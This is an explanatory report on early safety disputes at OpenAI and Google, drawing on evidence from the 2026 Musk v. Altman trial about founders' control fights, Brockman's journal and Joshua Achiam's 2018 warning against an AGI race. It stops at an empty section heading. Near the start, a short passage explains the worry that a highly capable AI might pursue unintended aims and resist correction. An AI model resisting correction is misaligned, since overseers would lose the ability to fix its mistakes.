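# Early Safety Disputes Inside AI Companies Racing to Build AGI, and the Evidence for Them

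## The companies, the aim of AGI and the 2026 trial

Since 2017, people working inside AI companies have warned that competition, or the push to sell products, could compromise safety. Outsiders can examine records of seven of these disputes, six at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one at Google. In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued about control, money and how to keep up with Google. A researcher challenged Elon Musk at an OpenAI staff meeting in 2018, and disagreements around a deal with Microsoft and the founding of the rival company Anthropic followed in 2019 and 2020. In 2023, reviewers at Google objected to the launch of the chatbot Bard, and OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Members of OpenAI's safety teams resigned in 2024. The latest dispute, in 2026, concerns security warnings and dismissals at OpenAI.

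Much of what the public knows about the OpenAI cases comes from one lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The suit concerned charitable donations, and the safety disputes came up incidentally.

### AGI and the argument about racing

Both companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, and companies define it differently. Musk told the jury that AGI arrives when AI becomes "as smart as any human". The AP article *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) sets a lower bar, defining it as technology that surpasses humans at many tasks. Any claim about how close a company is to AGI depends on the definition used.

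Some researchers think such a system would be dangerous because developers train it rather than write out its behaviour rule by rule, and so cannot be sure how it will act in situations unlike those in its training. People can notice and correct a fault in a weak system. A system more capable than its overseers might pursue an aim nobody intended and resist correction, so the first serious mistake could be permanent. Other researchers think this outcome is unlikely and worry more about harms already visible. Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. He testified mostly about the second kind of harm: discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who slide into psychosis. But he also testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

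That last point is the argument about racing. Developers in a race hurry because they expect a rival to get there first, which could reduce safety by leaving less time for testing. Testing a model, finding a dangerous behaviour, fixing it and testing again can take months, and a developer that delays alone gives its rivals time to catch up. The greater the advantage of being first, the more a developer loses by waiting. "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," Russell told the court, and if every developer believes that, each has a reason to test less than it would if the others agreed to wait. Even a well-intentioned developer may conclude that the safest course is to beat rivals it thinks are careless.

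Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue, investors, partners or rivals on when and how a company builds or releases a system. It overlaps with racing but is distinct, since a company with no close rival can still face it if its investors are waiting for income. Both pressures tend to be most acute in decisions about deployment, which means making a model available to users or customers.

None of this proves that a particular company skipped a particular safety measure. Revenue can also pay for safety staff, and a harmful product can drive customers away. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, testified that about 200 people there work on safety and that, in Kolter's experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. A board member is hardly a neutral witness, but the testimony shows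 why each case needs its own evidence in addition to the general argument.

### How OpenAI came to be, and what it became

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out to build AGI. Musk later testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers outlined what followed in a January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman* (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). After months of discussion, Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever decided that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, and in December 2015 they founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it (publish it for anyone to use), that nobody should profit privately from the organisation, and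 that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk gave about $38 million over the following years, including $12.7 million in office rent. One difficulty with the plan from the start was that OpenAI had to keep pace with Google to act as a counterweight.

By 2017 the founders had come to believe that AGI would need far more capital than donors would give. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a "capped return", meaning profit up to a ceiling, with a share of anything beyond it going to the nonprofit. An OpenAI representative put the ceiling at "north of $250 billion" in a deposition. OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the new company, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January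 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on profits, renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The Foundation keeps formal control with roughly a quarter of the shares; Microsoft holds 27% and other investors and employees 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. It is doubtful how much that control is worth, because the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Its board and the company's have the same members except for one person, as the Bay Area news site Piedmont Exedra noted in *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026).

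### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. The defendants were Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and Musk added Microsoft in November. Musk had founded a competing for-profit company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI has argued throughout that the suit was an attempt to hinder a competitor.

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial, which a judge may do only if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. She refused, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) reproduced on 15 January. She found that the evidence could support either side on whether Musk had attached conditions to the money and on when he learned what OpenAI was doing with it. Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, as Mekelburg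 and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. That left the jury with three of the dozens of claims in the wider lawsuit.

The main claim was breach of charitable trust. A donation for a specific purpose may create a trust, but a donation for a charity's general purposes does not, and the charity may spend it as its mission allows. Gonzalez Rogers gave the jury the example of a hospital, where a gift for research on a particular disease can create a trust but a gift to the hospital at large does not. Musk's lawyers said he had donated for AI to be developed safely, as open source and without enriching anyone, and that the 2023 deal with Microsoft broke those terms. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given general support without conditions, and had taken part in discussions about a for-profit arm before leaving. They added that the Foundation,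 with about $200 billion in assets, was among the best-resourced charities in the world.

The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit they received. The third was that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust, which could succeed only if a breach had occurred. Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order undoing the 2025 conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

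Each claim also had a deadline. If Musk knew, or should have known, before a certain date that he had grounds to sue, the claim was too late even if it had merit. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) explains the time limits, and the lawyer Sohini Chakraborty goes through the jury's form question by question in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cut-off date | Jury's answer |
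|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation | 3 years | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group | 2 years | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 | Not reached |

The deadlines put both sides in awkward positions. The defendants denied any wrongdoing, yet had to argue that Musk could have spotted the alleged wrong years earlier. They cited a September 2020 post in which Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk had suspected trickery as early as 2017, so he had to argue that he had only suspected a theft at that point, and that it did not happen until 2023.

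### How the trial produced its evidence

The most valuable part of the case for the history of the safety disputes came before the trial. In discovery, each side had to hand over relevant documents, even unflattering ones. These included emails and text messages among the founders, internal messages between Microsoft executives, and a private journal in which Brockman wrote about OpenAI's structure and his own prospects. Lawyers also took depositions, which are sworn testimony given before a trial, and Gonzalez Rogers told jurors to treat the recorded depositions they saw exactly like testimony given in the courtroom. More than 20 witnesses testified, and the lawyers put hundreds of documents into evidence.

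The jury of nine was advisory, so the judge could accept or reject its findings. She had split the case into a liability phase and then a remedies phase, as the Daily Journal reported in *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

The judge also limited the subject matter. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers early on, before the jurors had come in. She did not let Russell use the word "extinction", which she thought would prejudice the jury, and when Musk testified that the worst case was "that AI kills everyone", she told him not to make such statements again. Safety still came up because it was useful to both sides. Musk's lawyers said safe development was one of the purposes of his donation. OpenAI's lawyers used safety to question Musk's sincerity. They got him to agree that a for-profit AI company creates a safety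 risk and that xAI is such a company, and they called Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who had challenged Musk in 2018. The testimony about safety is therefore real evidence, given under oath and open to cross-examination, but lawyers elicited it to win an argument about a donation. Neither side had to prove that any warning was correct, or that the company would have acted differently if it had listened.

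### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had brought the first two claims too late. Following the instructions on the verdict form, jurors then skipped the remaining questions, having answered two of eight, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims, as AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

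The jury found that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue before the cut-off dates. It did not decide whether a trust existed or was breached, although MLex's notice describes the verdict as a finding that OpenAI and its leaders did not breach the trust. The finding counts against Musk's claim that he had no grounds to sue until 2023. It does not settle whether the founders promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, or whether they put money or speed ahead of safety. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The American Bazaar. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

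With no ruling on whose history is true, readers have to weigh two kinds of evidence for themselves. A contemporaneous record is a document from the time of the events, such as an email, a journal entry or the minutes of a meeting. A retrospective account is a description given later from memory, in testimony, an interview or a book. Contemporaneous records can still mislead, because people write emails to persuade and journals when angry, and lawyers choose which pages a jury sees. But nobody writing in 2017 could tailor their words to a lawsuit filed in 2024. Several witnesses in 2026 had reason to tailor their testimony, since Musk owned a competitor, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Achiam's was worth more than $50 million.

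Memory can also be wrong about simple facts. In 2023, Musk wrote in a public post that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI. When questioned under oath with the payment records available, he said "I was mistaken" about that figure and put the sum at $38 million.

Most people know even the testimony only at second hand. In its *Musk v. Altman trial* notice, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California offered live audio only from 4 May, after Musk had left the stand, and forbade anyone to record it. Apart from the official transcript, the record of what the witnesses said is mainly reporters' notes from listening, and their wording sometimes differs.

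## OpenAI's founders on control, money and the race with Google, 2017

The founders' quarrel began with the cost of computing. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that researchers had learned to link hundreds of processors and run one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle. Until then, he explained, Google's larger stock of machines had let it run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university lab could still compete. He now put the smallest competitive cluster at 10 to 100 times its former size. A month later he wrote that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the main chips used to train neural networks, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, a Google lab separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, he wrote, though he thought AGI might require less than $10 billion of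 hardware. OpenAI (2024) published these emails, with some redactions, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its response to Musk's lawsuit.

Sutskever's July email listed four things OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI": the best research results each year, more processors, more staff, and an overwhelming lead in hardware, perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. None was a safety measure, but Sutskever seems to have assumed that the leading developer would get to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born", in which case the plan for making AGI safe was to stay ahead.

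OpenAI (2025) told the court that it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and that by 2017 it clearly needed more than charity could provide. The public copy of the filing has blank spaces around this claim, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence for it. In November 2017, Brockman privately estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018. That upper limit is more than donors gave in all five years, but he added that extra money would not speed up the work at that point. The shortage was a forecast about later years, and a reasonable one if Sutskever was right about hardware.

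Musk had reached the same forecast early. In a December 2016 email, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Hayden Field summarises the email and dozens of other trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as a possible reason "to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018 and later become a government project. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

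These messages make it hard to argue that Musk opposed a for-profit in principle in 2017. The founders fell out over who would run it.

### Who would control the company

In August Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, met Brockman and Sutskever and sent Musk a summary of their worries. They could accept Musk's control for the first two or three years, but after that they wanted a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, whatever happened to the other founders. Zilis called this their one non-negotiable point. Musk replied, "This is very annoying," and asked her to encourage them to start their own company. Later that month Jared Birchall, the manager of his family office, asked whether to keep withholding Musk's usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk said yes.

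The talks continued anyway. Zilis reported that Musk would not accept less than 50 to 60% of the shares, and Brockman and Sutskever drafted a proposal that gave him 51.2% and each of the other three founders 11.01%. On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would have the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would fill three more seats. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company," he wrote, but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes.

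Musk also proposed a rule that would have let him prevent that dilution. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, six would have to agree, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any new director for as long as he wanted. Two days after the email, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation to house the new OpenAI.

Then Sutskever and Brockman changed their minds. On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they doubted it because he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. He had also argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They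 answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so a resignation would no longer restrain him. The founders all feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman wrote that it made no sense to guard against that by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

They were also suspicious of Altman, and asked why he wanted the title of chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They were blunter about themselves, admitting that they had let the hope of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions and had therefore not pressed the question of control. This is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, since the people with the safety concern recorded at the time that they had kept quiet because of money. Their claim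 that they had never raised the concern with Musk is only partly true, because Zilis had passed it to him in August. They seem to have raised it, dropped it while the shares were on offer, and then reconsidered.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not give any more money until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. He added that his earlier offer no longer stood. He did not respond to the argument about control. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

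Musk testified in 2026 that he had meant his majority to shrink quickly, and that his partners "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He thought they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. He was right that they had backed out, since they admitted in the email that they had been about to commit. His account of their motive is weaker, because in the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire, though they also admitted that money influenced them. The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reports Brockman's testimony that Musk stormed out of a meeting after the others refused him absolute control, and that Brockman "actually thought he was going to hit me".

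The objection to one-man control was a safety argument in the sense that it concerned what a person might do with AGI and would apply to anyone in Musk's position, but it did not address whether the system itself would behave safely. Control of the board also mattered to safety in practice. When Altman planned OpenAI with Musk in 2015, he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and whoever controlled the board would have controlled that check. But the objection also suited two founders who stood to lose power if Musk won. Musk's reply was about loyalty and money. By OpenAI's account, his demand for a majority had even less to do with safety, since he said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI has published no record of that call.

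### Tesla and the prediction of "certain failure"

By OpenAI's account, Musk set terms for staying in early October. Brockman and Sutskever were to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a time and agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They considered the terms but never accepted them. Within weeks Musk was arguing that OpenAI should become part of Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. The staff did not want to work there. In September, when discussing whether Tesla might buy Cerebras, Brockman and Sutskever had already raised the concern that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which was different from OpenAI's mission. The same concern could apply to any for-profit OpenAI that took investors' money, including the one they wanted.

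Over the winter the founders looked for donors and considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Musk rejected the coin offering on 31 January 2018, in an email that began, "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google." Without "immediate and dramatic action", he wrote, everyone except Google would become irrelevant. He saw two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and thought both might be possible at once. OpenAI's timeline describes his warning more narrowly, as a prediction of failure "unless we merged into Tesla".

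Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI the previous June, made the case for Tesla alone. He wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete with Google. By publishing its research, it might even be helping Google "for free". Becoming a for-profit would attract investors, he argued, but building a product would distract the researchers, and the investors might push the company in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build a fully self-driving car in two or three years, and revenue from car sales would then pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk endorsed this and sent it to Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of success was small. *OpenAI reveals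 emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported the line about Google in March 2024, after OpenAI had released it.

Musk's argument here was about resources. He distrusted Google with AGI, so he thought falling behind was dangerous, but he did not warn that hurrying might be dangerous too. Brockman did, in his reply the same evening. He wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that it should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He also wrote that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit. Yet in the same message he asked for custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 employees by the end of 2020, and predicted that OpenAI would solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. That prediction let him oppose a reckless race while planning to compete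 in one. Musk left the board in February.

### What Brockman wrote in his journal

Brockman's journal covers the weeks between the September break and Musk's departure. The dispute over the journal is mainly about whether Brockman and his partners were honest with Musk, but it also bears on how sincere their commitment to the nonprofit was. Musk's lawyers quoted several lines in a court filing. OpenAI replied on 16 January 2026 with *The truth Elon left out*, which sets those quotations beside longer extracts and adds commentary.

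The earliest disputed passage comes from notes of a phone call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI "remain" an essentially philanthropic endeavour. In the notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and suggests a "B-corp or C-corp" (a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company). The lawyers' account is seriously misleading, because they took a phrase from a plan to change the nonprofit and used it as evidence that he wanted to preserve it. Still, Musk did want the new company to have a philanthropic purpose, said it was "absolutely vital" to keep the moral high ground, and did not want to shut the nonprofit down.

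OpenAI goes too far in the other direction when it claims in its commentary that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", a nonprofit and a for-profit side by side. On the call, Sutskever said that keeping the nonprofit next to an ordinary company was less appealing than a new entity bound to the mission, and Musk agreed. Musk said only that the nonprofit should exist "in some form", and nobody proposed that it should control the company.

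The other passages are from 6 November. Musk's lawyers said his partners "secretly had other plans", and quoted Brockman: "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp." In the longer text, just before this line, Sutskever tells Altman and Brockman that his preferences are not set in stone and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman says he mostly wants the two of them to be motivated. Brockman reached his conclusion after a breakfast with Sutskever, and added that it was "not super clear how we get there". Tom's Hardware left out the "not", which made him sound confident. The context makes the plan look less settled but does not weaken the preference for a b-corp. The word "truly" suggests that they had been less definite before.

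OpenAI says the founders' preference for a for-profit was no secret because they had shared it with Musk and his staff. That is clearly true of the summer, when everyone was negotiating over one. It is less clear whether Musk knew in November that they still wanted a for-profit, and wanted it without him.

#### The lines about honesty

Brockman wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." The next lines make this look more like a decision about what he could truthfully tell Musk than a confession: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape." To his credit, he was trying to avoid a false promise. But he also thought a conversion within three months was possible, and the statement he drafted, though accurate, would not have told Musk which outcome he preferred.

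Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found enough in the passage to let a jury consider Musk's fraud claim, which he later dropped. She contrasted it with a September email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The two are hard to reconcile. But Zilis was reporting a wish second-hand, and in the same exchange she told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else. They had not yet given that guarantee, so they could not have broken it. At trial, Brockman testified that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026).

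A later line is the hardest for OpenAI to explain. Brockman could not imagine a conversion without "a very nasty fight", in which Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He said the dishonesty would be "about still wanting to do the for profit just without him". Musk's lawyers left out the last three words when they quoted this, which makes Brockman appear to be hiding a wish for a for-profit, something Musk had also wanted. In the full line, he is hiding the wish to exclude Musk. This weakens Musk's claim that he was defending the nonprofit, but it does little to make Brockman look more honest.

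OpenAI says Brockman was imagining what would happen if he and Sutskever accepted Musk's terms and later converted to a for-profit anyway. They never accepted, so in OpenAI's account "No one ever lied to Elon". Brockman's use of the future tense fits this reading. But the defence addresses false promises, and Brockman described a failure to disclose. He already wanted the for-profit, and a few lines earlier he had written that "the true answer is that we want him out". Musk lacked that information whether or not they accepted his terms. Brockman also wrote that Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him.

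What Brockman and Sutskever told Musk might settle the point, but OpenAI's extract doesn't show it. An ellipsis follows the line about honesty, and the text resumes with Musk's side of a meeting, at which he doubted that donors would ever give $10 billion but encouraged the others to try. The commentary also quotes lines from the same entry that help OpenAI's case but are missing from the extract, such as Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out". The post leaves out other lines from that autumn, including some quoted by CTech, in which Brockman writes "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would choose. OpenAI's version is longer than the one in Musk's filing, but OpenAI is a defendant in the lawsuit and chose what to include.

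The post also omits an August entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo then asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion of his stake, and Brockman conceded that he had not. The entry is consistent with what he and Sutskever told Musk and Altman in September about the appeal of a financial return, but it cannot show that money was his only motive.

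#### "Morally bankrupt"

After the meeting about fundraising, Brockman wrote in his journal that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In context, he was giving a reason not to do it, and Musk had just been supportive. Brockman testified that he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*. He said such a vote would have served the mission, but "it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror". His explanation is plausible, because the founders were considering a vote at the time and could hardly have converted OpenAI against Musk's wishes while he sat on the board. But in that journal sentence he condemned the conversion and did not mention a vote.

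The founders never voted Musk out, but after he left they created a for-profit without him. That was consistent with Brockman's objection if he had objected to expelling Musk, but not if he had objected to converting without him. OpenAI can point out that Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance in March 2019, and that Musk asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the new company. OpenAI also says it offered him shares several times and he declined.

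Observers at the trial disagreed about whom the journal had damaged. Gary Marcus, a critic of the company, wrote in *What matters (or should matter), at the Musk-OpenAI trial* that Brockman had described deceiving Musk without remorse. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the case for The Verge, thought the order of events was hurting Musk's side by the second day of Brockman's testimony, because the emails and texts showed Musk proposing to take charge and then withholding money. Both can be right, since Musk tried to use his donations to win control, and his partners, at least for a time, kept from him their hope of going on without him.

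## Joshua Achiam's warning to Elon Musk, February 2018

When Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, he explained his decision at an all-hands meeting attended by 50 to 60 people, almost the whole organisation. One of them was Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined as an intern in 2017 and had been a full-time employee for about two months. Achiam told Musk that a race to build AGI would be unsafe and, by Achiam's account, Musk called him a jackass.

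Most of the detail comes from Achiam himself, who testified for OpenAI on 13 May 2026, the last day of testimony before closing arguments.

### The exchange

Achiam said Musk began by citing a conflict of interest, according to Local News Matters. Tesla was about to speed up its AI work, and Musk expected to recruit engineers who might otherwise join OpenAI. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to work separately to move faster. Lopatto and Field (2026), in their trial notes for The Verge, add that Musk talked about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first.

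Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race. Achiam joined in and told him it was an "unsafe proposition". He explained in court that people knew so little about AGI that creating it without first making sure it was safe would be reckless. Musk's plan had seemed to him "obviously unsafe and reckless", "based on our understanding at the time". He said they had "a pretty tense exchange", and then Musk "snapped and called me a jackass".

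OpenAI's culture may help explain why someone so junior argued with the organisation's co-chair in front of everyone. Achiam described the OpenAI of 2017 as something like a university lab, where most people were doctoral students or recent graduates, and in a lab it is normal to challenge the speaker. He also barely knew Musk, and testified that seeing him in the office was "a bit like seeing Bigfoot through Plexiglass".

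At the next all-hands meeting, Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden donkey on it as a reward for standing up to Musk. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that David Luan, who also worked at OpenAI at the time, gave it together with Amodei.

Achiam was objecting to what Musk might do after he left, so OpenAI itself had no decision to make in response.

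### Who was going to race

Press reports differ on which company Musk wanted to use to race Google. Lopatto (2026), in *Behold, the Elon Musk jackass trophy*, wrote only that he had talked about wanting to race ahead of Google. AInauten's short summary, which has the same title, described a plan to race OpenAI ahead of Google. That makes little sense, since Musk was announcing that he had lost confidence in OpenAI and was leaving.

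Tesla is the much more likely answer. The month before, Musk had argued that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, and Achiam remembered him talking about Tesla's plans at the meeting. Trial documents also point to Tesla. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) describe an email to Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, in which Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and had decided to try to create one through Tesla. In messages with Shivon Zilis, he said OpenAI had essentially no chance against DeepMind, particularly if he focused on AI at Tesla.

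Musk gave the jury a more ordinary reason for leaving. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that SpaceX and Tesla both had serious problems, and that Tesla was so close to bankruptcy that he was sleeping at the factory. The email to Newell makes it hard to believe that this was his only reason. If it was, the safety staff had little to worry about, because a car maker on the edge of bankruptcy could not have outspent Google. Musk may well have had both motives, and he may have told the staff about the one he thought would interest them.

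The conflict of interest also dated back to at least 2017, when Musk hired Karpathy for Tesla while still on OpenAI's board. According to Lopatto and Robertson, Musk wrote that people at OpenAI would want to kill him for it but that it was necessary. He had also told people at Neuralink that he had no problem with them recruiting from OpenAI. Asked about this in court, he said people should be free to work where they like.

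### What Musk said about the insult

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, brought up the insult in his opening statement. He told the jury that safety had not been a priority for Musk and that Musk had denigrated the employees who worked on it. "Jackasses is what he called them," Savitt said, as quoted in Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. Savitt referred to more than one employee, but the story Achiam told two weeks later involved only one.

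Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then asked him about it on 29 April, presumably so the jury would hear Musk's version before Savitt cross-examined him. Reports of his answer differ. According to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026), Molo asked whether he had ever called an OpenAI employee a jackass, and Musk said it was possible. He added that he did not lose his temper or yell, but "Sometimes you have to use language that gets people out of their comfort zone." According to a Verge article from the same day, which Digitpatrox republished, Musk also conceded that he might have called someone a jackass.

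By the time Achiam testified, The Verge was describing Musk's testimony as a denial. In their notes from 13 May, Lopatto and Field wrote that Musk had denied calling anyone a jackass and had said only that he might have made a friendly remark, such as "don't be a jackass". Lopatto went further in the article about the trophy, writing that Musk had denied the incident took place.

The reports from 29 April deserve more weight, because the reporters wrote them within hours of hearing the answer and two of them independently recorded a concession. If those reports are right, Lopatto was too harsh in saying that the trophy made Musk "look like a liar". Even if Musk did deny it, his account is close to Achiam's. "Don't be a jackass" is still a rude thing to tell a researcher who has just asked about safety, and after eight years either man could have the wording slightly wrong.

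The main disagreement is about tone. Achiam testified that "This was not friendly" and that Musk was upset because someone had challenged him. Musk claimed to be generally even-tempered, but Lopatto and Robertson each noted that he raised his voice at Savitt during cross-examination that day. Brockman's account of the angry meeting in 2017 also casts doubt on Musk's claim. None of this can establish what Musk said in February 2018, but it makes Achiam's description of him easier to believe.

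### The trophy and the 2023 newspaper report

The trophy is the only physical evidence of the exchange. On the morning of 13 May, before the jurors came in, OpenAI's lawyers handed it to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had them read the inscription aloud for the press. The trophy is shaped like the back half of a donkey, though Lopatto wrote that from a distance it looked like a prize from a children's baseball league.

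The last two words of the inscription, "Never stop being a jackass for safety," are evidence of what Achiam's colleagues thought the argument had been about. Without those words, the inscription would show only that his colleagues knew about the insult and found it funny. Lopatto's article gives the short version in its text and the long one in the description of the photograph. The long version is almost certainly correct, because Achiam gave it in his testimony and it matches the description of the object itself. The reporter who left off "for safety" was probably just quoting the funnier part.

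Musk's lawyers objected to the trophy. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that witnesses could talk about it but that jurors would not see it, or even a photo of it, unless Musk's side gave OpenAI a reason to introduce it, according to The Verge's *Here’s the jackass trophy that the jury didn’t get to see* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers did display it in court, as The American Bazaar reported, but the jury was not in the room. The ruling may also have shaped the cross-examination, because suggesting that Achiam invented the story would probably have given OpenAI a reason to introduce the trophy. According to reports of the questioning, Musk's lawyers asked Achiam about his money instead.

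The trophy supports Achiam's claim that an insult happened and that colleagues connected it with safety, but it cannot show what Musk had said about racing or whether Achiam had understood him correctly. The date given for it also comes from people's memories, because nobody has reported a date on the trophy itself.

In March 2023, the Wall Street Journal's profile *The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader* described Musk's farewell talk, his belief that he had a better chance of creating AGI at Tesla, a young researcher's question about safety, the insult and the trophy. Musk first sued in February 2024, so OpenAI's lawyers cannot have made up the story for the trial. But the profile came out five years after the meeting. Musk had been criticising OpenAI in public since at least 2020, and people at the company already had reasons to tell unflattering stories about him.

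### Achiam's shares

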